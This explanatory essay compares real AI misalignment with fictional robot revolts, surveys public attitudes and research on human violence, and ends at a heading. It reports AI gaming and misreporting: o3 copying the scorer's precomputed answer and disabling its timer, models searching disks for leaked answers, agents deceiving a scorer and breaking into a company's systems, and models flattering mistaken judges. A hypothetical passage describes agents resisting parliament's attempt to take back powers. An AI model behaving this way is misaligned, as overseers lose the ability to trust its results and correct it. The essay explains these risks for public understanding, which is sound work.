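# Would misaligned AI resemble the robot rebellions of science fiction?

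## What the question asks

A misaligned AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Experts disagree about how much harm such a system could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel, some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Most people first encountered the danger in fiction, where machines turn on their makers and try to exterminate them. The question here is how closely a real misaligned system would resemble those machines, which is separate from how likely a disaster is.

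The misalignment that researchers meet in practice is much less dramatic than the armed uprisings usual in films. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a small program that would run as fast as possible. The program o3 wrote searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed for comparison, and submitted that instead of doing the work. It also disabled a mechanism that the scorer needed to time it properly, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when the testers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan kept to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

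Nothing about o3's cheating suggests a grudge against the testers. METR considered it fairly benign because it was easy to spot and o3 openly described what it was doing. The same behavior can do more damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had worked together for days to trick their test's scorer.

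How people picture misaligned AI decides what they look out for. Someone who expects an uprising will watch for threats and relax about a system that is polite and useful but cheats. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, compares the danger to a coup, which is hard to observe because the people involved will do whatever hides it. METR warns that developers can make the hiding worse, because penalising all the cheating that a monitor catches also trains the model towards cheating that the monitor misses. The picture also affects how people prepare. An army and an off switch are sensible precautions against open revolt, but they are of little use if a safety test's results have become meaningless without anyone noticing.

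### How developers make AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers don't write the rules for its behavior. Instead, training software changes the numbers little by little to improve the output. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, which makes it able to continue almost any kind of writing found there. In the Safety Report's example, a model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can produce more of it.

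Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Sometimes the score comes from people comparing answers. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A model on its own only returns text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that runs a loop, which lets it act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. As *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes it, the software first sends the model a task. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back. The loop ends when the model replies without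 requesting a tool. If the loop is connected to a bank account or a company's servers, a fault in what the model learned can cause it to mishandle the money or the servers.

### How misalignment arises without malice

A badly specified goal can cause misalignment. Developers can't directly score whether a model is honest and useful, so they score something close to it, such as whether a human judge approves of its answer. Karnofsky gives the example of a judge who holds a mistaken belief and marks down a true answer that contradicts it. The model could be learning the rule "answer truthfully" or the rule "say whatever the judge will believe is true". Both rules score equally when the judge is right, but the second scores higher when the judge is wrong, so training favours it in the long run.

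Karnofsky argues that a capable enough system would gain by learning a theory of the judge's blind spots, even if honesty is a much simpler rule to learn and does nearly as well. He adds that truthfulness on open-ended questions is not simple either. He is writing about systems far more capable than those of his day, but the Safety Report describes an experiment that found a modest version of the effect. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate.

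Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend, as o3 did when it wrote a program that skipped the work. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its score in those tests, and takes the cheating as evidence that a habit from training carried over. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the scoring code. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

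Gui tested whether models still search for a leaked answer when there is none to find. Gui gave them twenty hard programming tasks, blocked the network, and removed the future versions of each project, which would have contained the answer. Nearly every model searched anyway. Typically a model made an honest attempt first, and when that stalled it searched the project's history, then the storage underneath the history, then the rest of the disk. Gui regards this as a learned shortcut, not a sign of intelligence. The result is good evidence that the habit is common among models, but because the tasks were chosen to be hard enough to provoke cheating, it is poor evidence of how often the habit appears in everyday work.

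A model can also learn the wrong thing even when its score is sound. The Safety Report describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

Finally, a model that can continue a love poem can also continue a blackmail letter, and post-training does not always suppress the second ability. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The Safety Report counts this as misalignment simply because nobody intended it. One plausible source of these threats is human writing, which contains many of them.

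### The five claims of the rebellion picture

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, opens *What failure looks like* with the stereotype of "a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise", and goes on to say that failure will probably look different. So doubts about the film version are not confined to people who think AI harmless. But "the film version" is several ideas at once. Call the whole pattern the rebellion picture. It makes five claims:

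- **Hostility:** the machines resent or hate people. A household robot takes orders for ten years, comes to loathe the family, and injures them for that reason.
- **Common cause:** the machines act as one side. Delivery drones, banking software and factory robots from rival companies all turn on their owners on the same day.
- **Open revolt:** the machines declare themselves. A system seizes the television channels and tells viewers that human rule is over.
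- **Violence:** the machines use physical force. Armed drones fire on a crowd.
- **Extermination:** the machines aim to kill everyone. The governments have surrendered, and the drones go on hunting survivors.

A system can pursue an aim without hostility or inner experience. The chess computer Deep Blue, in Karnofsky's example, aimed at checkmate in the sense that it calculated which moves led there and chose them. It did not need to want checkmate as a person wants food, or to dislike its opponent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat, since developers train systems in complex strategic behaviour whether or not those systems experience anything.

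The five claims can come apart, and some invented cases show how.

In a hypothetical takeover without violence, a country spends fifteen years handing its budgets, hiring and procurement to AI agents from a dozen rival suppliers, because the agents do the work better and more cheaply. Each agent has targets to meet and has learned that it misses its targets when it loses its budget. When parliament votes to take the powers back, the agents lose the paperwork, reroute the payments and file appeals, and they keep the powers. Parliament has lost control, although nobody fired a shot or announced a takeover and the agents never joined forces.

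Misaligned AI could also cause deaths without a takeover. In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives an agent the job of shortening its waiting list. Patients can be removed from the list if they fail to answer two messages, so the agent starts sending messages at four in the morning. Several people die untreated before a nurse notices the pattern and the hospital switches the agent off. The agent has no power beyond the list and does not resist.

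Only a far more powerful system could cause extinction without hatred. A system that ran most of the world's industry, with the single aim of expanding computing capacity, could cover farmland with power stations and data centres until the planet could no longer feed anyone. Humanity would die out, but the claim of extermination would still be false, because the system would have no attitude towards people and would not aim at their deaths.

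The least alarming case is an AI that is hostile but powerless. An airline's chatbot, for example, might respond to a rude customer by saying that it despises human beings and will see them all dead, but it can only rebook flights.

The full rebellion picture needs all five claims to be true, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim had an even chance and that none affected the others. All five would then be true about 3 per cent of the time (one half to the fifth power). In reality the claims do affect each other, since a machine that hated people would presumably be more willing to shoot them. That raises the figure, though never above one half. This arithmetic is no reason to feel safe, because the country in the first case would be no better off if robot armies turned out to be a fantasy.

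### Power, force and survival

Arguments about AI catastrophe often run together whether AI could take power, whether it would do so by force, and whether people would survive.

A takeover means AI systems gaining effectively all power over the world against human wishes, by whatever means. Misalignment alone would not be enough to cause one. According to the Safety Report, a loss of control would also require abilities great enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a position in the world that provides the opportunity. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might keep even an unaligned system under control with sufficient safety measures. The counterargument is that power helps with almost any aim, so a system might seek it without wanting to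 rule.

Force is only one way to gain power, and people can lose control without anyone seizing it. Disempowerment means people losing control over their future, whether or not anyone is killed. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to represent its citizens, and a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Each step can be someone's lawful decision. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction, and that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to stop it. They therefore call for measuring how much influence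 people have already lost and protecting what remains.

Whether people would survive is a separate question. When Karnofsky writes of AI "defeating" humanity, he means that AIs rather than people determine what happens in the world, which might involve killing people or only containing them. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three conditions that a surviving population might face. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people lose the means to build a decent life, including food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A population could be comfortable but thoroughly disenfranchised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost their say. Bales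 cautions that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

Public debate tends to reduce all of this to one number, "p(doom)", a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in September 2026, including 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such figures wild guesses, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. As Axios notes, some people who give these numbers mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. So one person who says 20 per cent may mean a catastrophe that kills everyone, while another may mean one that nearly everyone survives.

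## Machine revolt in fiction and what audiences take from it

People imagined obedient machines long before they imagined rebellious ones. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices who serve him faithfully. Greek legend also credits him with making Talos, a bronze giant that guarded Crete by throwing stones at pirates. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on workshops with more than 150 experts, calls Talos the first killer robot, but he never turned on his owners. The report's model for a creation that does is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), though the creature is flesh, not machinery. About a century later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek set the revolt in a factory, and his version contains all five claims of the rebellion picture.

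### Why the fictional machines revolt

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A company manufactures artificial workers and sells them worldwide, and governments buy them as soldiers. At first the robots feel nothing. Then a visitor who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make them more like people, and they become able to resent their position. They form a union, issue a leaflet ordering the death of every human, and carry out the order. They spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

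The robots have the motive of an oppressed class, and Čapek was writing three years after the Russian Revolution. But he did not take their unity for granted. The company's director plans to prevent future uprisings by making robots of different nationalities, with different languages, so that they will hate one another and never unite, but he thinks of this too late.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a single computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that does not exist, and two astronauts agree in private to disconnect it. HAL reads their lips and kills four of the five people on board. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him put it at risk. Kubrick never spells out the cause, but Arthur C. Clarke explains in the novel he wrote alongside the film that HAL's orders to hide the mission's real purpose from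 the crew conflict with its basic function of reporting accurately. HAL doesn't hate anyone and has no allies, and an identical computer on Earth even concludes that HAL has made a mistake.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, the machine acts in self-defence. Skynet, an American military network, takes over strategic defence and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet, which one character says decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond", responds by firing missiles at Russia, knowing the counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

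The machines of *The Matrix* (1999) won their war against humans long before the story starts. They keep people in pods as a source of electricity and feed them a simulated world so they never find out. The rebels do not know which side struck first, only that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The science doesn't work, as one of the journalists complains in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026. A human body is a poor source of power, but farming people gives the machines a reason not to kill everyone.

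The table sets these works against the five claims, together with the later version of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

| Work | Motive | Hostility | Common cause | Open revolt | Violence | Extermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Oppression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for one man |
| *2001* | Conflicting orders | No | No, HAL acts alone | No, HAL hides its plans at first | Yes | No |
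| *The Terminator* | Self-defence | Unclear, since Skynet sees people mainly as a threat | Yes | Surprise attack, then open war | Yes | Yes |
| *The Matrix* | War with the makers, then a need for energy | Yes, in at least one character | Mostly | Open war, then concealment | Yes | No, the machines farm people |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | Revenge by former servants | Yes, but not in all of them | At first | Open in the first war, hidden before the second | Yes | They try, then give up |

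Violence is the only feature common to every row of the table. HAL is the least like a rebel and the closest to what researchers call misaligned, because its makers gave it instructions it could not reconcile and it found a solution they would have rejected.

Other well-known stories depart further from the picture. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in a building to die. Geoff Brumfiel, the NPR journalist who complained about the batteries, finds this film the most frightening because the audience learns at the end that it never knew what the robot was thinking. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" has no revolt. People depend on a vast automatic system for everything, and then it breaks down. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, benevolent machines run a whole society.

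### *Battlestar Galactica*

The two versions of *Battlestar Galactica* give its machines, the Cylons, different origins. In the 1978 original, the first Cylons were a reptilian race that built robot soldiers and then died out, and the robots kept the empire going. When the story opens, the robots have been fighting humanity for a thousand years. They offer peace through a human traitor, Baltar, and destroy the human fleet when it gathers for the signing. This version has plenty of hatred and slaughter, but it is a story of alien invasion rather than rebellion, since people did not make the Cylons.

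The remake that began in 2003 turned the invaders into former servants. People on twelve planets, the Colonies, built the Cylons to make life easier, and the Cylons rose against them. The first war ended in an armistice, and the Cylons left for a world of their own. The Colonies sent an officer every year to an agreed meeting place, a remote space station, but for forty years no Cylon came. A late episode explains that the Cylons had been trying to build themselves bodies of flesh, and that they stopped fighting because five older, human-looking Cylons from elsewhere offered to help if the war ended.

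The attack that breaks the armistice looks very little like an uprising. A Cylon agent who passes for a woman becomes the lover of Gaius Baltar, here a vain scientist who works on the Colonies' defences. He gives her access to the defence computers, and she plants backdoors in the navigation program that most of the fleet uses. When Cylon fighters arrive, they send a signal that disables the human warships. Nuclear weapons then destroy the cities of all twelve planets. *Galactica* survives because it is an old ship about to become a museum and its commander has never let anyone network its computers. About fifty thousand people out of billions escape.

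In *Battlestar Galactica*, any of the survivors might be a Cylon. King (2009) explains in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Gaius Baltar* that the human-looking Cylons come in only twelve models, and that when one dies, its consciousness passes into a new body, so it keeps what it learned. Some do not know they are Cylons. Much of the series is about the suspicion this causes, and the survivors do almost as much damage to each other as the infiltrators do to them.

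The Cylons are also divided. The human-looking models keep the metal soldiers, the Centurions, obedient with a device that limits their reasoning, repeating what people once did to all Cylons. Two Cylons who have lived among people come to believe that the massacre was wrong and persuade many others. The Cylons call off the pursuit, but later find the survivors' new settlement and occupy it, supposedly for its own good. Eventually the models split over whether to lobotomise their fighter craft, which have begun refusing to attack. One faction frees the Centurions, who shoot the leaders of the other. The first faction then allies with the humans.

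The hatred comes largely from one model, Cavil, who looks like an old man. He resents his makers for giving him a weak human body when he could have had a machine's senses, and he wants to prove that their affection for humanity is misplaced. The series ends with people and Cylons settling together on prehistoric Earth and letting the Centurions leave in their own ship.

The 2003 series Battlestar Galactica fits the picture of a robot rebellion in its first war and in the scale of the killing. It differs in the long deception and the reliance on a trusted program, and later in the civil war and the peace. But these differences do not make the Cylons a realistic forecast of misaligned AI, because the plot depends on Cylons who want children, quarrel about God and fall in love.

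### Why drama favours revolt

The Royal Society says fictional AI so often looks human partly because films need bodies on the screen and actors to play them. Storytelling also favours conflict, since a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Studios repeat themselves for financial reasons, approving new films on the evidence of old ones, as Lana Wachowski, a director of *The Matrix*, has complained. News editors in a hurry also choose familiar pictures, and the Royal Society found that many British outlets favoured the Terminator for stories about AI safety.

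A villain also needs a motive that an audience can follow. Cavil is a resentful son, and the robots of *R.U.R.* are workers with a grievance. A film about o3 cheating in its programming test would be hard to make because it would give an actor nothing to play. Isabella Hermann writes in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* that science fiction often presents AI as an all-powerful threat, a human-like threat, or both. Either kind works well in a drama, regardless of what the technology can do.

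Many of the stories are also about people. Gizmodo's *Battlestar Galactica Didn't Need Outer Space* treats the series as a thought experiment about what would happen if slaves suddenly became cleverer and stronger than their masters. The episodes about the Cylon occupation include suicide bombings and executions, and King connects the series with the wars of its decade, including the American and British presence in Iraq. King also warns against matching each character to a real person or country. The Royal Society suggests that the fear of domination by AI may echo colonial history, in which one group justified ruling another by claiming to be more intelligent.

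If a fictional machine revolt stands for slavery or war, its author took the machines' motives from human history. The story may portray very well what slavery does to masters, but it is not evidence that a real AI system would resent its work.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, offer a broader explanation. They sort the stories common in the English-speaking West into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope to live for ever, and fear becoming less human. They hope for freedom from work, and fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will gratify their desires, and fear that they will stop needing one another. They hope that AI will give them power over their enemies, and fear that the AI will turn on them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair dominance and uprising. On their account, the fear of something like Skynet naturally accompanies the wish for an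 unbeatable weapon, and is only one of four fears people have about AI.

The same technology has inspired much friendlier stories in Japan. According to the Royal Society, the best-known intelligent machine there is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat, and Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool. This suggests that Western history and taste explain a good deal of the Western preference for stories of revolt.

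### What people say they fear

The idea of a robot rebellion is widely known. Hermann cites a 2019 German survey in which 76 per cent of respondents recognised the Terminator by name. It is harder to establish whether people believe in such a rebellion, and the most detailed figures predate the chatbots that most people now know.

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in Britain through an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. It asked those who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, 42 per cent gave a plausible account of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 people, about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother's love, came up six times,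 and *The Terminator* came up twice.

The respondents then considered the four hopes and four fears. The table gives the results for the fears.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

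More people worried about machines replacing them than about an uprising. The uprising figures may overstate belief in a film-style uprising, because respondents saw the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which did not mention hatred, violence or killing. A person could agree with it while imagining something like the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that their statements for obsolescence and alienation overlap, so the gap between those two figures means little.

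Other evidence suggests that people find machines with bodies more frightening than those without. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports on a British survey for the Royal Society in which people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that helps the police predict crime or doctors diagnose disease. Films might explain this, but it might also be because a car can run someone over, while the harm from a biased police program is harder to see.

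GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that all such polls are hard to interpret, partly because "AI" covers many things and its meaning keeps changing. Someone who told a pollster in 2019 that AI was frightening may have been thinking of a humanoid robot, while someone who says so today might be thinking of a chatbot or of losing a job.

### Whether the stories change opinions

A survey cannot establish that science fiction films make people worry about machines, even if it finds that frequent viewers worry more. People who already distrust technology may enjoy films that match their views, or an interest in technology may lead people both to watch the films and to worry. To show that science fiction affects people's views, researchers have to change what people see or hear and compare the results.

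Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to scare the public. In Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe their experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which tested whether people objected more to the weapons when the question called them "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the one about the weapons and half got it afterwards, to test whether a reminder of the films made a difference.

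Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Their opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, this difference is evidence that the reminder had some influence on those viewers. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation.

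Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) reports an experiment in which support for autonomous weapons rose when the researcher presented them as more necessary. So a military argument could change people's minds, although a frightening name had not. In a separate article, Carpenter concludes that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening, and that campaigners express this fear rather than create it. She adds that the name does seem to affect media coverage.

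Carpenter and Young's experiment measured only what a reminder adds for people who have lived among these stories all their lives, a limitation they could hardly have avoided. If the stories had already influenced nearly everyone, through jokes and news pictures as well as films, a reminder would add little, and the experiment would find no effect despite that influence.

Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. The experiment shows that a film can influence how people think about robots, but it does not support the idea that every robot film teaches people to fear them.

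The most recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), separates what people can imagine from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

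Students easily imagined bad futures, often drawn from films. Many first thought of *The Terminator*, and one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were vague, or much like the present with better household appliances. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

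Yet few of them treated the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought it exaggerated something true. They tended to put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few reacted against the pessimism and became more favourable to AI. Students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI tools, and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions.

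The students were a small and unrepresentative group, and an interview about the future of robots invites talk of films. They could also give only their own impressions of what had influenced them. Still, the interviews, like the experiments, suggest that fiction affects what people picture much more than what they believe will happen. If so, a person who mentions Skynet may just be using the closest word they have for AI that nobody controls.

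### "Skynet Day"

Journalists and commentators used that word in July 2026, when news came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The date of the announcement, 22 July, became known online as "Skynet Day". WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the incident to HAL reading the astronauts' lips and to the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. It also says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

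The comparison is partly apt because, as in the films, a system did something serious that its makers had not foreseen. But Skynet attacks people because it fears them, while the agents were trying to trick their test's scorer. Readers who know only the nickname could easily get the motive wrong, and developers need to understand the motive to know what to fix.

The films can also encourage people to argue about whether an event was dramatic enough to be real. HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* (2026) reports that after the initial excitement, an alternative explanation circulated online, particularly among computing and security specialists who were suspicious of OpenAI's account. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company describes the power of its own product, but the nickname "Skynet Day" probably added to the suspicion by making the announcement sound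 like an advertisement for a film.

People have used the Terminator films and their fictional AI, Skynet, as shorthand for worries about military AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem of having machines that can decide to kill before people have agreed on rules for them. When reports appeared that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to help identify targets, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. Lavender ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, and the army says that officers check its suggestions independently. The danger there is that people will trust a faulty ranking or use an accurate one for a bad purpose, which is a different problem from a machine rebelling.

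### Misleading stories or useful warnings

Some critics say that stories of machine revolt frighten people too much. The Royal Society warns that false fears could lead to bad regulation and keep people from using beneficial technology, and that a focus on humanoid robots could distract from duller problems such as privacy and biased decisions. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) likewise describes a gap between the familiar killer robot and the questions that policymakers will face in the near future. It examines almost 100 recent works of science fiction in search of better material.

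*Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) goes further, arguing that reading fiction literally damages the world and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence began in fiction. That account of the idea's origin may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the threat is real. Writers imagined submarines and journeys to the Moon before engineers made them possible. The case for the danger has to rest on how AI systems work and what they do, which people can assess without reference to fiction.

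The other complaint is that the stories reassure people. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI for sounding like a film plot, and that a disaster two hundred years away gives nobody a reason to act now. They also point out that someone who pictures AI risk as a robot with a gun has no picture of the less dramatic kinds. This seems the more serious problem for misaligned AI, because a company can truthfully say that its product is nothing like Skynet even if the product cheats. Still, the evidence is thin, because it comes from what a few dozen students said, and nobody in that study measured whether the resemblance to fiction made a particular warning less convincing.

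Defenders of the stories reply that they keep people thinking about a danger that is otherwise abstract. The stories have probably led more people to ask who can switch a machine off than any technical report has. Cameron said in 2024 that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing", and in a 2023 interview he called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger because it leaves no way to de-escalate. Scott Detrow, another of the journalists in the NPR discussion, doubts that AI is anywhere near seizing nuclear missiles but cannot believe that nobody in power is questioning where the technology is heading. Many of the Budapest students also thought that the films raised fair questions about control and dependence, even if the plots were absurd.

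The defence works best for the broad idea that people might build something they cannot control, and is much weaker for the details, which come from the needs of drama and from human history. The stories also differ in how they mislead. A viewer who remembered only the opening attack in the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* would know to worry about a trusted program that nobody had checked properly, while one who remembered HAL would know that a machine can kill without hating anyone.

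The effect on policy is even less certain than the effect on the public. Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a connection between popular culture and international policy but rarely test it by observation. She interviewed campaigners against autonomous weapons to help fill the gap. The Royal Society's workshops heard evidence that science fiction also significantly influences AI researchers, including their choice of career, and called for a large survey to measure this influence. The stories may also affect AI models, which learn from text that includes them.

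## Whether machines would inherit human violence

Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and also a violent one, so many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more violent. That expectation makes sense if violence comes with intelligence, but much less if people are violent because of how their ancestors lived and bred, since no machine has such ancestors.

### How much killing people inherited

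Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, estimated how often people would kill one another if they took after their animal relatives. They gathered records of causes of death in 1,024 mammal species and calculated, for each, the share of deaths in which one member killed another. They counted infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups for animals, and war, murder, infanticide and execution for people.

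The average across mammals was 0.3 per cent of deaths. Related species tended to have similar levels, which were low among bats and whales and high among primates. From humans' place in the family tree, the team predicted a figure of 2 per cent, nearly seven times the average. Their estimate for the earliest primates was slightly higher, at 2.3 per cent, which suggests that the tendency is far older than humanity.

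The team then compared the prediction with evidence from more than 600 human populations. Rates in prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the predicted 2 per cent. They were higher than predicted in most later periods, but are lower in modern states. Chimpanzees and bonobos also differ sharply in how often they kill, although they are each other's closest relatives. Gómez and colleagues infer that culture can strengthen or weaken an inherited tendency. They advise caution about the historical figures, which varied widely within each period.

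A single percentage also does not distinguish between kinds of killing. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, criticise Gómez and colleagues for combining infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults. In their own data on 100 primate species, infanticide occurred in 65 per cent, while 22 per cent killed adults from other groups and 19 per cent killed adults from their own. Species that killed in one of these ways were more likely to kill in the others, but those that chased, hit and bit each other more often were not clearly more likely to kill. The data show only whether a species had ever killed in each way, not how often, but they are still evidence against the idea that a species is either aggressive or peaceful in general.

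### Impulsive and planned violence

Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist who studies chimpanzees, distinguishes reactive aggression, which is impulsive, like a punch thrown in an argument, from proactive aggression, which is planned, like an ambush. *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2018) argues that people are unusually slow to lash out but unusually ready to plan an attack. Chimpanzees are also ready to plan attacks, but they lash out much more readily than people do. Bonobos are calmer than chimpanzees and show little planned aggression.

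Wrangham thinks people disagree so much about human nature because they have different types of aggression in mind. Those who call humans peaceful are thinking of how rarely people lash out impulsively, while others are thinking of planned violence such as wars and executions. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), he said the two types involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so selection can change one without the other. Breeders have produced rats with more planned aggression and less impulsive aggression.

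In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) reports that fights within a group are 100 to 1,000 times rarer among people than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. He suggests that once people had language, weaker men could plot together to kill a bully. In his account, these executions removed the most hot-tempered men over some 300,000 years and left a species that was calm but good at organised killing. Wrangham calls the process self-domestication, because selecting farm animals for tameness has similar effects. He concedes that the theory is hard to test, partly because nobody knows when language became good enough for people to conspire.

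An AI system has no temper, so Skynet's panicked response to its operators is a poor guide to what a real system might do. Developers do train AI agents to plan, but such an agent would lack a reason to plan a killing. Humans' reasons for doing so may have a long evolutionary history.

### Whether war is in human nature

Scholars disagree about how long humans have fought wars. Some argue that war goes back to the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Others argue that it appeared in the last ten thousand years or so, as people settled down and acquired things worth fighting over.

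In Scientific American's *War Is Not Part of Human Nature*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that war has a recent origin. He accepts that people have always been capable of killing, but distinguishes murder from war, which requires organised groups. The earliest widely accepted evidence of collective killing, from Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, dates to around 12,000 BCE. In the southern Levant, archaeologists have found no persuasive evidence of war before about 3200 BCE, although the conditions that usually lead to it had existed there for thousands of years. Ferguson argues that the highest estimates, such as that war caused a quarter of all prehistoric deaths, come from choosing sites with many wounded skeletons and ignoring the many excavations that found no signs of violence.

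Ferguson also disputes the comparison with chimpanzees. He examined killings at 18 research sites with a combined 426 years of observation. Of 27 killings of adults and adolescents from other groups, 15 took place in two episodes totaling nine years. That is about 1.7 killings a year during those episodes and 0.03 a year the rest of the time. He blames the episodes on disturbance by people. The clustering alone does not prove this, since human wars also come in bursts.

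The archaeological argument has a weakness too. Ferguson himself notes that only one in three or four projectile wounds marks bone, so a lack of damaged skeletons does not prove peace. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, finds some truth on both sides, concluding that small-scale war probably existed before farming but that cooperation between groups is also part of the evolutionary inheritance.

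People probably inherited some tendency to kill one another, but how much they do it depends heavily on circumstances. Even if they had also inherited a strong drive to wage war, that would not show that intelligence causes violence.

### The argument that AI has no reason to dominate

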